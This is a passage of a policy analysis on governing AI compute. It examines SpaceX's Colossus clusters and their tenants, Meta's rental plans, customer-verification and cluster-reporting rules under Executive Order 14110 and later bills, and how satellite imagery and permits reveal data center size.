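Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips, which makes it awkward for training one large model. The chips in a training run usually work in step and exchange results after each round, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. A tenant that mostly answers users' requests can give each type of chip separate work and lose little efficiency.

SpaceX also had a better place to train, Colossus 2. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, quoted Musk's September 25, 2026 count of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s there. The company had moved the training of Grok 5 to the site by May, and serving Grok to users did not use all the capacity this freed. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Grok trailed the models of Anthropic and OpenAI in revenue and capability, and described the capacity that SpaceX rented out as unused. The rental of all of Colossus 1 is better evidence of low use than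 the AI division's 2025 loss of roughly $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, because heavy spending could also explain the loss.

By September the rentals covered much more than spare capacity. The original contracts with Anthropic and Google covered about 435,000 chips, more than half of the 780,000 that Musk counted at the two sites, and Anthropic's fee has more than doubled since. But SpaceX is adding chips quickly. Musk expected at least 440,000 more GB300s by the end of November and hoped for another 220,000 in December.

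SpaceX may want much of this capacity back. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors that most of the contracts commit the parties for about six months, so that the company can later move chips to Grok. A customer check would no longer cover chips that SpaceX takes back for its own models.

### Meta's plans to rent out machines

Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026, that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess computing capacity (Stanciuc 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense" (Dina 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

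Anthropic emerged as a possible first customer for Meta on July 17. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reported early talks to lease about $10 billion of computing from Meta. *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (The News International, 2026), which drew on the New York Times, described a two-year agreement with monthly payments. That would be a little over $400 million a month, a third of what Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. There is no evidence that the companies signed the agreement.

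On its second-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) still described renting out compute as a possibility. It told investors it saw an opportunity in selling to other companies through APIs, business agents and "potentially selling compute directly."

An API here means a hosted model service. A customer sends a question or document to a Meta model running on machines that Meta controls, receives the answer, and usually pays by the amount of text processed. The customer cannot load its own model onto the machines, so it cannot use them to train one from scratch. It might collect the answers as training material, but it would need other chips to do the training. Meta would know its customers' accounts and could look for misuse, but counting chip-hours would not help detect anyone else's frontier training. A customer check designed to find large training runs therefore has little purpose here. The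 check would apply if Meta rented out the machines themselves, because the customer would then choose the software.

Meta has meanwhile kept renting computing power from others. In June it signed deals with the data center company Crusoe for about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). On December 2, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to renting 375 megawatts from Crux AI, as well as Google's own AI chips from Google Cloud. Trading Center's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI*, which relayed the report, stressed that the terms could still change.

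A customer check would be more complicated if a developer sublet machines that it rents. If Meta rented machines from Crusoe and sublet some to Anthropic, Crusoe would know Meta as its customer, but only Meta would have a contract with Anthropic. The check would have to go through Meta to identify the actual user, so Meta would need the same duties as any other reseller.

### Five cases for a customer check

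Suppose Congress required every compute provider to verify its large customers, American or foreign, and to report any that used enough computing to perform 10²⁶ operations. That rule would be broader than the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, which covered only foreign customers.

#### Anthropic on Colossus

SpaceX would verify Anthropic's identity, which would take little work because Anthropic has published a prospectus and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The useful information would be how many chips Anthropic had, of what type and on which dates.

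Epoch AI rates Colossus 1 as equal in computing power to about 275,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud customer, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days, so the report would come quickly. But Anthropic would trigger the report even if it used every chip to answer users' questions. Crossing the threshold would show that Anthropic had enough computing power to train a frontier model, which is already clear from its prospectus.

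SpaceX's bills would also contain less information than the customer check was designed to use. Anthropic pays monthly for reserved capacity, so an invoice shows only how much it could have used. To learn how hard the chips worked, SpaceX would need readings of power or network traffic. A regulator couldn't work backward from the price either, because rates vary widely. On the original terms, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per chip-hour and Google about $11.50, compared with the $2 assumed for Larkfield. Google may be getting newer chips, and an analyst at Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the shortage lets SpaceX charge a premium.

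Still, the government would have a second record of Anthropic's computing, kept by a company with little reason to protect Anthropic. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and Musk publicly attacked Anthropic in February. But if Anthropic is Customer B, it supplies more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, so SpaceX may hesitate to offend it. SpaceX could also use the check as an excuse to study a rival's workload, so the rules would have to keep the monitoring data away from xAI's researchers.

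SpaceX's report also wouldn't cover all of Anthropic's computing, because Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda as well. A regulator would have to combine all these companies' reports to find the total.

#### Grok on Colossus 2

A customer check here would require SpaceX to verify itself. Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus names its supplier as SpaceX.AI LLC, formerly X.AI LLC. The subsidiary that rents chips to Anthropic is therefore the renamed xAI, so there may be no internal invoice between a data center company and an AI laboratory.

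The check could still help indirectly. If the government knew how many chips SpaceX had and how many each tenant rented, it could subtract to find the most that Grok could be using. On September's figures, subtracting the 435,000 chips in the original Anthropic and Google contracts would leave 345,000, some of them rented by tenants whose chip counts are unpublished. That many chips of the kind at Colossus 2 could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about six days, so the upper limit would be far too high to show whether xAI had trained a large model.

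An acquisition can also take a user out of the reach of customer checks. Cursor was sharing Colossus 2 as a separate company in June. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's parent, Anysphere, for $60 billion, and Gerut listed the acquisition among the causes of the third-quarter rise in AI revenue. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, it can no longer check it as an outside customer, though the same chips may be doing the same work.

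#### Meta on a neocloud

A neocloud such as CoreWeave or Nebius would verify Meta and record the chips and hours it used. Crusoe would do the same if it runs the machines under its contracts with Meta. The check would work much as Egan and Heim intended, because another company keeps the records and could end Meta's access. Meta was never wholly out of reach of such a check, which would cover more of its computing as it rents more.

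However, Meta can decide what to run on the rented machines. It could keep a training run out of the reports by doing it on its own campus and using the rented machines for experiments or for serving users. A regulator could not tell from the neocloud's records alone that anything was missing.

A provider may also depend heavily on Meta. Meta is reportedly seeking 375 megawatts from Crux AI, which would be 75 percent of the 500 megawatts Crux plans to offer in 2027. If the deal goes through, cutting off Meta could ruin Crux's business. Google Cloud would have more customers to fall back on, but it would be monitoring a competitor, which would raise the same confidentiality problem that Anthropic has with SpaceX.

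#### Meta on a data center leased from a financing vehicle

At Hyperion, Meta's landlord is its joint venture with Blue Owl's funds. Meta is the venture's minority owner and also manages the property. If the law treated the venture as a provider, it would have to verify Meta as its customer, but it would learn nothing that it did not know when it signed the lease.

It would not learn much about the computing either. The venture can report the length of the lease and the electrical capacity of the buildings. But Meta will run the machines, so the venture has no count of chip-hours, and electrical capacity does not show how many chips are present or what they do. A new rule could require landlords to install meters and pass on the readings, but that would monitor buildings rather than identify customers, since the tenant is already known.

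This case may already matter in practice. Heffernan reported that Hyperion had 1,632 megawatts of computing equipment running in October, well above the June figure for Colossus 2. The number comes from a secondhand copy of Epoch AI's database and is surprisingly high for a campus still under construction, so it needs confirmation.

#### A foreign start-up on Colossus 2

Fjellvik, a hypothetical Norwegian start-up, asks SpaceX for 20,000 GB300s for 120 days. SpaceX would put it through the same identity check as Larkfield and then count its chip-hours. If each GB300 does two and a half times the work of an H100, Fjellvik would reach 10²⁶ operations on about day 108.

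Of these five customers, Fjellvik is the only one whose identity is in real doubt, and the government would learn the most from checking it. An unfamiliar company might be a front for owners in a country to which American firms may not sell advanced chips. SpaceX could stop the work before the model was finished, and it would lose less by doing so because 20,000 chips are a small part of its fleet.

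Even the narrower 2024 draft would cover Fjellvik if the Commerce Department finalized it. The draft would require no training reports on Anthropic, Google or Reflection, because all three are American. The unnamed customer might be foreign. SpaceX told investors what that customer will pay and when payments start, but not its name, which they don't need to value the contract. A customer check would give the name to the government.

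### Could SpaceX report on its own training?

Congress could also take up Egan and Heim's suggestion about internal use and require SpaceX to file the same report on Grok that it files on its tenants. The extra cost should be modest because SpaceX would already need a system for counting its tenants' chips. Regulators could compare Grok with rented training runs because the reports would use the same units. A false report could bring a penalty, and the engineers who ran the training would know it was false.

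Suppose xAI used 100,000 GB300s for 30 days. At the rates used above, the chips would carry out about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and SpaceX would have to report the run on about day 22. If SpaceX classified 40 percent of this work as serving users, the training total would drop to 8.3 × 10²⁵, and SpaceX would not have to report the run.

SpaceX might make that decision honestly, since reinforcement learning can look like serving and the same chips might switch between training and serving during the day. A cloud provider avoids the problem by counting every chip-hour a tenant rents. If SpaceX counted all its own chip-hours the same way, Grok would always be over the threshold, and the report would not show when xAI had trained a new model.

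#### The conflict of interest

The main objection is that SpaceX would be deciding these questions about its own work. It could gain time and avoid scrutiny by classifying Grok's work as serving, while judging Anthropic's more strictly. Regulators would receive both reports from SpaceX and might not notice that it had used different rules for each.

SpaceX and Google have already found such overlaps hard to manage. Google is both a customer and a competitor of SpaceX, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns about 4.9 percent of SpaceX. NTV's *Google-SpaceX işbirliği derinleşiyor* (2026) reports that Don Harrison, a Google executive, left SpaceX's board on November 4 after 11 years, and that Musk said there were too many conflicts of interest. A board member can leave to resolve a conflict, but SpaceX cannot separate itself from xAI so easily, because the same subsidiary rents out the chips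 and develops the model.

Nvidia's sales records would offer a partial check on the number of chips, but Nvidia has a financial stake in SpaceX. Asianet Newsable reported that Nvidia held nearly 123 million SpaceX shares, worth almost $21 billion at the end of June. According to Axios, Nvidia had also invested $800 million in Reflection, one of SpaceX's tenants.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on SpaceX's word alone, but a weaker reason to drop the report. Companies also calculate their own taxes, and that system works fairly well because the tax authority can inspect their books and punish them for lying. A signed report likewise gives an inspector a specific claim to check.

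#### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could start with the 780,000 chips that Musk counted in September, which would provide 23.4 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If tenants rented 435,000 of them, their share would be about 13 million chip-days. SpaceX would have to account for the other 10.4 million or so as training, serving, maintenance or idle time. The auditor could compare SpaceX's answer with purchase records, the number of chips installed and the electricity used in each hall.

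Having tenants makes SpaceX's own training easier to audit, even though a customer check doesn't cover that training. Anthropic and Google know how many chips they received, and neither would want to pay for chips that xAI was using, so SpaceX could not easily hide a training run by attributing its chips to a tenant. At a campus that Meta uses alone, no customer could confirm any part of the chip count, and an auditor would depend on physical evidence and Meta's own logs.

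Dividing Grok's share between training and serving would be harder. The auditor would need the software records that show which job ran on which chips, and SpaceX's engineers control those records. Comparing a sample of the records with power and network readings might reveal crude falsification. But people could still honestly disagree about whether some reinforcement learning counts as part of a particular training run, unless someone first wrote rules for deciding.

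The company would probably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. An auditor chosen this way can still resist the company, as PwC's treatment of the Valor leases suggests. But PwC was applying established accounting rules, and a public company must be audited. An auditor of computing would have neither advantage until a government set the rules and required the audit.

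Even then, timing would remain a problem, because xAI could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a week. An auditor who visited once a quarter might find an accurate record of the run, but xAI could have released the model weeks earlier.

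## Could the owner of a large cluster be made to report it?

A government can require a company to report a large cluster or training run whether or not anyone rents the machines. The United States came close to a permanent rule of this kind. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect such reports. The department carried out one survey and drafted a quarterly reporting system that could have covered both Meta and xAI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

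### The order and the draft rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the department 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do harm. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

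The order set temporary reporting thresholds. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any cluster in a single data center that had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

On January 26, 2024, the department sent a mandatory pilot survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*, an article on the news site FedScoop, reports that the department concluded from the pilot that the information would be "vital." The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge that claim.

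The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the permanent system in a September 2024 draft rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run or new cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. It would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and 14 days to fix any incomplete answers. Once a company had reported, it would have to confirm each quarter whether it had anything to report, until it had gone seven quarters with nothing.

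This schedule suited training runs that lasted months, but Colossus 2 would need only about five days for 10²⁶ operations. If xAI decided on such a run on April 16 and finished it on April 21, it would first report the run on July 15, and its detailed answers would be due in mid-August at the earliest.

The bureau had to ask about four topics, mostly concerning models: training and its security, the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not include the location and computing power of a cluster, which the order had specifically demanded. The bureau could have asked about them anyway, because the list was open-ended. But little on the list would have applied to a neocloud with a huge cluster and no model of its own.

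The draft was also somewhat unclear about who had to report. It covered American companies and their foreign branches, so a subsidiary incorporated abroad would apparently not have had to report unless it was located in the United States. The draft also did not define possession, so it does not settle whether xAI or Valor possesses the chips at Colossus 2 that xAI runs but Valor formally owns. A rule that required the operator to report would avoid this problem. When Meta rents from a neocloud, the neocloud would report the cluster and Meta would report the training run.

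The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to study whether American industry can support national defense. Egan and Heim had expected that covering in-house compute would need new legal authority, but the order relied on this existing law. The bureau argued that military suppliers would build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know who could make these models and whether the models were reliable and secure. That argument works well for a count of companies and clusters, which resembles an ordinary industrial survey, but is weaker for a permanent demand for safety tests on commercial products.

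### Which clusters would have counted?

An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 101,000 chips. xAI's Colossus cluster was well over that threshold in February 2025, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, which calculate at the same speed. In September 2024, with its first 100,000 chips, it would have been about 1,100 chips short. Under the draft, xAI would probably have had to report it anyway, because it planned to expand the cluster within months.

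Meta's Llama 3 clusters, with 24,576 H100s each, reached only about a quarter of the reporting threshold for clusters. The largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is also below the 10²⁶ threshold for training runs. One of these clusters, running at 34 percent of its rated speed, could do that much computation in about 53 days. Meta could therefore train its largest model of 2024 without triggering either threshold. If it had trained one model on the same cluster for about 140 days, the run would have passed 10²⁶ operations and become reportable, though the cluster would still have been below its own threshold.

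These results depend on how many bits the chips use for each number. An H100 is rated for twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted that the order did not specify a number format, though 16-bit was the most likely. Nvidia also quotes doubled speeds for sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros, but developers seldom use it in training. The 2024 draft excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it still did not specify a number format.

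| How operations are counted | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ per second | Llama 3 cluster, 24,576 chips | Colossus, September 2024, 100,000 chips | Colossus, February 2025, 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | About 101,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | About 50,500 | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | About 25,300 | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

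A company with 60,000 H100s could therefore argue that it was far below the reporting threshold, while the bureau could argue that it was above it. Both texts refer to a theoretical maximum, which seems to mean the chip's speed in the fastest number format it supports. Neither text names the format, though a sentence doing so would have settled the question.

### Splitting the cluster

Suppose a developer puts 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers. Together they can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but each site can perform only half that many. Neither would count under the order, which applied its threshold to each data center separately. The 2024 draft dropped the single-site condition and would have counted the two sites as one cluster if the network between them ran faster than 300 gigabits per second.

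Sites joined by a slower link would still have counted as separate, and the slower link might not have hindered training much. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Sending a full copy at 300 gigabits per second takes about 22 seconds. That delay would severely slow training if the sites had to exchange results after every training step, which takes seconds. It would hardly matter if each site trained alone for an hour or more before they merged their results. Researchers have trained smaller models this way, though the method can reduce quality somewhat.

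Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether developers could arrange their hardware to evade registration in this way. He recommends registering clusters by their computing speed, the total memory of their chips, or both. Memory helps because the simplest methods of distributed training require every site to hold its own working copy of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. But 81 H100s have that much memory, so a threshold low enough to cover every possible site would also cover many universities.

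The threshold for training runs is harder to avoid by splitting a cluster, because the total number of operations stays the same however many sites share the work. But that total comes from the developer's own logs. A government can find a large cluster by looking for a building with an enormous power supply, so a developer that splits its cluster can leave the government relying on the logs alone.

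### After the order was revoked

The draft rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as not enacted in November 2024, and there is no sign of a final version since. Trump's revocation removed the instruction behind the rule but left the Defense Production Act in place. An older order, Executive Order 13603, also gave the department its general survey powers. A later president could probably restart the reports without Congress, although a successor could stop them just as easily.

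A law would last longer. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and would have required data centers above it to report to a new office in the Commerce Department. It would also have required companies that sell AI chips to check their customers, but only foreign ones, so it would not have covered Nvidia's sales to Meta. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

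The data center bills of 2026 mostly concern electricity, water and pollution. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop new construction until Congress passed a set of AI laws. In the meantime, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use and financing vehicles, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The bill covers liquid-cooled or densely packed data centers above 20 megawatts, and any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale.

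Another bill, from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would require every AI data center above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version in June. A separate House bill would require developers of AI-focused data centers to disclose certain information before they build. FastDemocracy's *HR 8488* (2026) shows that it went to committee in April.

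These power thresholds would cover smaller clusters than the Biden order did. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 drew about 139 megawatts, so 50 megawatts would supply roughly 36,000 H100s and 20 megawatts about 14,000, or somewhat fewer after cooling. A Llama 3 cluster, at about 34 megawatts, would be over Sanders's 20-megawatt limit but under Beyer's 50-megawatt limit, unless the rest of the site took the total above 50. A company also cannot change its electricity use by choosing a different number format. But neither bill would require companies to report a site's computing power, and the number of operations per megawatt rises with each generation of chips.

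Other laws and bills base their thresholds on the computation used to train a model. The *Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the European Union's figure as 10²⁵. These rules apply to a developer wherever it trains, but a government can't learn from them alone where the large clusters are.

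Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the Frontier Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring also expects new data center bills, mainly on energy and the environment (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Congress could add a cluster register to one of them, since the owner would already be reporting on the same building.

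### Cost and confidentiality

The bureau estimated that its 2024 draft would apply to at most 15 companies, all of them large, and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million. Meta alone planned to spend at least $125 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the cost is a weak objection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That frequency now looks too low, because a company with a cluster like Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ operations many times a year. The bureau would therefore have more runs to ask about, but companies already keep track of their large runs to allocate their chips.

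Confidentiality is a more serious concern. One government office would hold the security arrangements and test results of every leading American developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The bureau called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense, but this ban does not prevent hacking.

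The risk is much smaller for clusters than for models. SpaceX and Meta have already told investors a good deal about their sites. A register listing only each cluster's location, operator, chip types and computing power would add little to what a competitor can already find out. Congress could create one without collecting details of models.

### A threshold that ages

A fixed threshold covers more companies as chips improve. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second took about 101,000 H100s in 2024 but now takes only about 40,000 GB200s. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two Colossus sites, the price of a cluster that reaches the threshold fell from about $5.3 billion to $3.3 billion. By June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 11 times the threshold's computing power.

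Better training methods, by contrast, can keep developers under the threshold. If a developer can produce an equally capable model with half the computation, a model that would once have exceeded the threshold may now fall below it. Raising the threshold to spare smaller companies would exempt more such models. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds.

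Both the order and the draft provided for the department to update the thresholds regularly, which is quicker than amending a law. The department would still have to choose between covering too many companies and missing some important ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that computing power can be detected and counted, whereas data and algorithms are harder to track. Officials can count the chips in a cluster before anyone has trained a model on it. At that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a threshold is more useful for deciding whom to question than for judging how dangerous a model is.

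### False reports

The 2024 draft had a procedure for following up on incomplete answers, but no procedure for checking that answers were true. The Defense Production Act would have allowed such checks, since it lets the government inspect records and premises and take testimony under oath. But a company that willfully refuses to provide information faces a fine of at most $10,000, which is trivial for anyone who can afford such a cluster. The act also allows up to a year in prison, which is more likely to deter the executive who signs the report.

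Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting as ways to catch evasion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip manufacturers report their production and sales to an international registry. If Nvidia reported selling 300,000 GB300s to a company that had declared clusters with only 200,000, an inspector would have good reason to ask where the other 100,000 were. Together, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, well over the threshold.

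The registry would have to track each chip after its first sale. Even then, a list of current owners would show Valor as the owner of the chips it leases to xAI, although Valor doesn't run them. Sales records also could not reveal an unreported training run on chips that a company had declared correctly.

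## What can outsiders see of a cluster that its owner runs alone?

Outsiders can usually find a large AI data center and estimate its size fairly well, but they cannot see what its machines are computing. Satellite images, permits and company statements show where xAI's Colossus 2 is and roughly how many chips it can power, but not whether xAI is training a new Grok model there this week or answering users' questions. An inspector would need measurements from inside the building to learn that, which would require either the owner's cooperation or a law that compels it.

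### Finding the site

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a large site needs a great deal of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as a key reason such sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists backup generators and an electrical substation as other features its analysts look for. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

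The analysts often start from a news report or company announcement, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

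In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. By December 3, the group estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and expects to miss many below 100 megawatts, so a site's absence from the database does not mean that its owner has hidden it.

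Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outside fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as owners pack more power into each building.

### Estimating its size

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from a photograph by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. It then uses a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

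Power estimates based on photographs can vary by a factor of two, TechSpot reported, because a photograph doesn't show how fast a fan turns. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But it had adjusted its model using the same figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. Its broader analysis suggests that four out of five power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 946 megawatts, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

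The analysts can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. A regulator that wanted to rely on such estimates would probably have to train its own analysts.

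Permits provide a second estimate. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the documents can show the number and power of those generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates from several kinds of evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Prometheus is more complicated because Meta has spread it over tents, conventional data centers and leased space in other companies' buildings. Epoch AI used land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate its power at 691 megawatts, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

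Epoch AI bases its most reliable power estimates on the number of chips. It multiplies that number by the server power per chip, then adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. The owner is often the only source for the number of chips.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026, Epoch AI disputed Musk's description of Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt site with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's post of January 19, included in 3DTested's copy of the article, concluded that the site could not run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach one gigawatt in May.

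The prospectus figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2 imply that each GB200 needs about 1.9 kilowatts, or 2.2 with Epoch AI's extra 14 percent. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 350 megawatts of cooling could support at most about 160,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment in mid-January, which corresponds to the first 110,000 chips, a fifth of the number Musk had given. His count for the site reached 550,000 in September, eight months after the dispute.

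It is harder to say when Colossus 2 reached one gigawatt, because companies use the unit for different things. In its prospectus, SpaceX reports "nameplate compute draw," which is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one needs. This leaves out cooling and does not measure how much electricity the chips use. The figure for March 31 was 1.0 gigawatt, but it covered both Colossus sites. Epoch AI's estimates for early April add up to 830 megawatts. SpaceX's figure may be higher because it includes chips that were installed but not yet switched on.

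Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 alone had 946 megawatts of IT power as of June 15. Adding cooling and other overheads at the ratio Epoch AI normally uses for such sites gives about 1.3 gigawatts for the whole facility, up from about 0.7 in early April. The facility therefore probably passed one gigawatt during the spring, about when Epoch AI had predicted, although its computing equipment alone was still below that level in June.

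The 946-megawatt figure is based partly on SpaceX's own disclosures. The clusters described in its prospectus add up to about 830 megawatts, and the extra 14 percent brings the total to 946. Epoch AI checked the total against the cooling equipment in its images, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the turbines, which could support about 900. The agreement is good evidence that SpaceX did not greatly exaggerate its figures.

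It would be much harder to show that SpaceX had understated the number of chips. Bavto (2026) reported that Musk told investors the company's goal was to have "far more power cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs," because the chips are the expensive part. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* relayed an estimate, based partly on aerial photographs, that the power supply at Colossus 2 would grow from 0.4 gigawatts in January to 2.4 by the end of the year. After overheads, 2.4 gigawatts could run roughly 750,000 chips. SpaceX could therefore install 200,000 more chips than Musk announced in September without adding any equipment that a satellite could see.

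SpaceX's later statements are consistent with one another. The company reported 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Colossus 1 and the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 would need about 1.6 gigawatts. But an owner that wanted to hide chips could easily make its own figures agree.

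Suppliers' records are harder for the owner to control. In 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues used disclosures from Solaris, a listed company that rents gas turbines to xAI, to show that xAI accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts in the company's order book. Such records can reveal an expansion before it appears in an image, although they too concern electricity rather than chips.

### From power to training time

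An estimate of a site's power can be converted into the shortest time its chips would need for a training run. The calculation for Colossus 2 in June has five steps:

1. Dividing 946 megawatts by 1.14 leaves about 830 megawatts for the AI servers.
2. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 437,000 chips, close to the 440,000 in SpaceX's prospectus.
3. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so together they can perform about 1.1 × 10²¹.
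4. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35 percent of their rated speed, close to the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assumed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.
5. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about three days and 10²⁷ about 30.

The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. For Prometheus, it uses Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimate of computing power equal to 770,000 H100s.

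| Cluster | Chips | Useful operations per second | Days to 10²⁶ | Days to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June estimate | 437,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 | 30 |
| The same, if true power is 1.4 times lower | 312,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 | 42 |
| The same, if true power is 1.4 times higher | 611,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 | 22 |
| Colossus 2, Musk's September count | 550,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 | 24 |
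| A quarter of the September chips | 137,500 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 | 96 |
| Prometheus, mid-2026 | Equal to 770,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 | 43 |
| A 100-megawatt site with GB200s | 46,000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | 290 |

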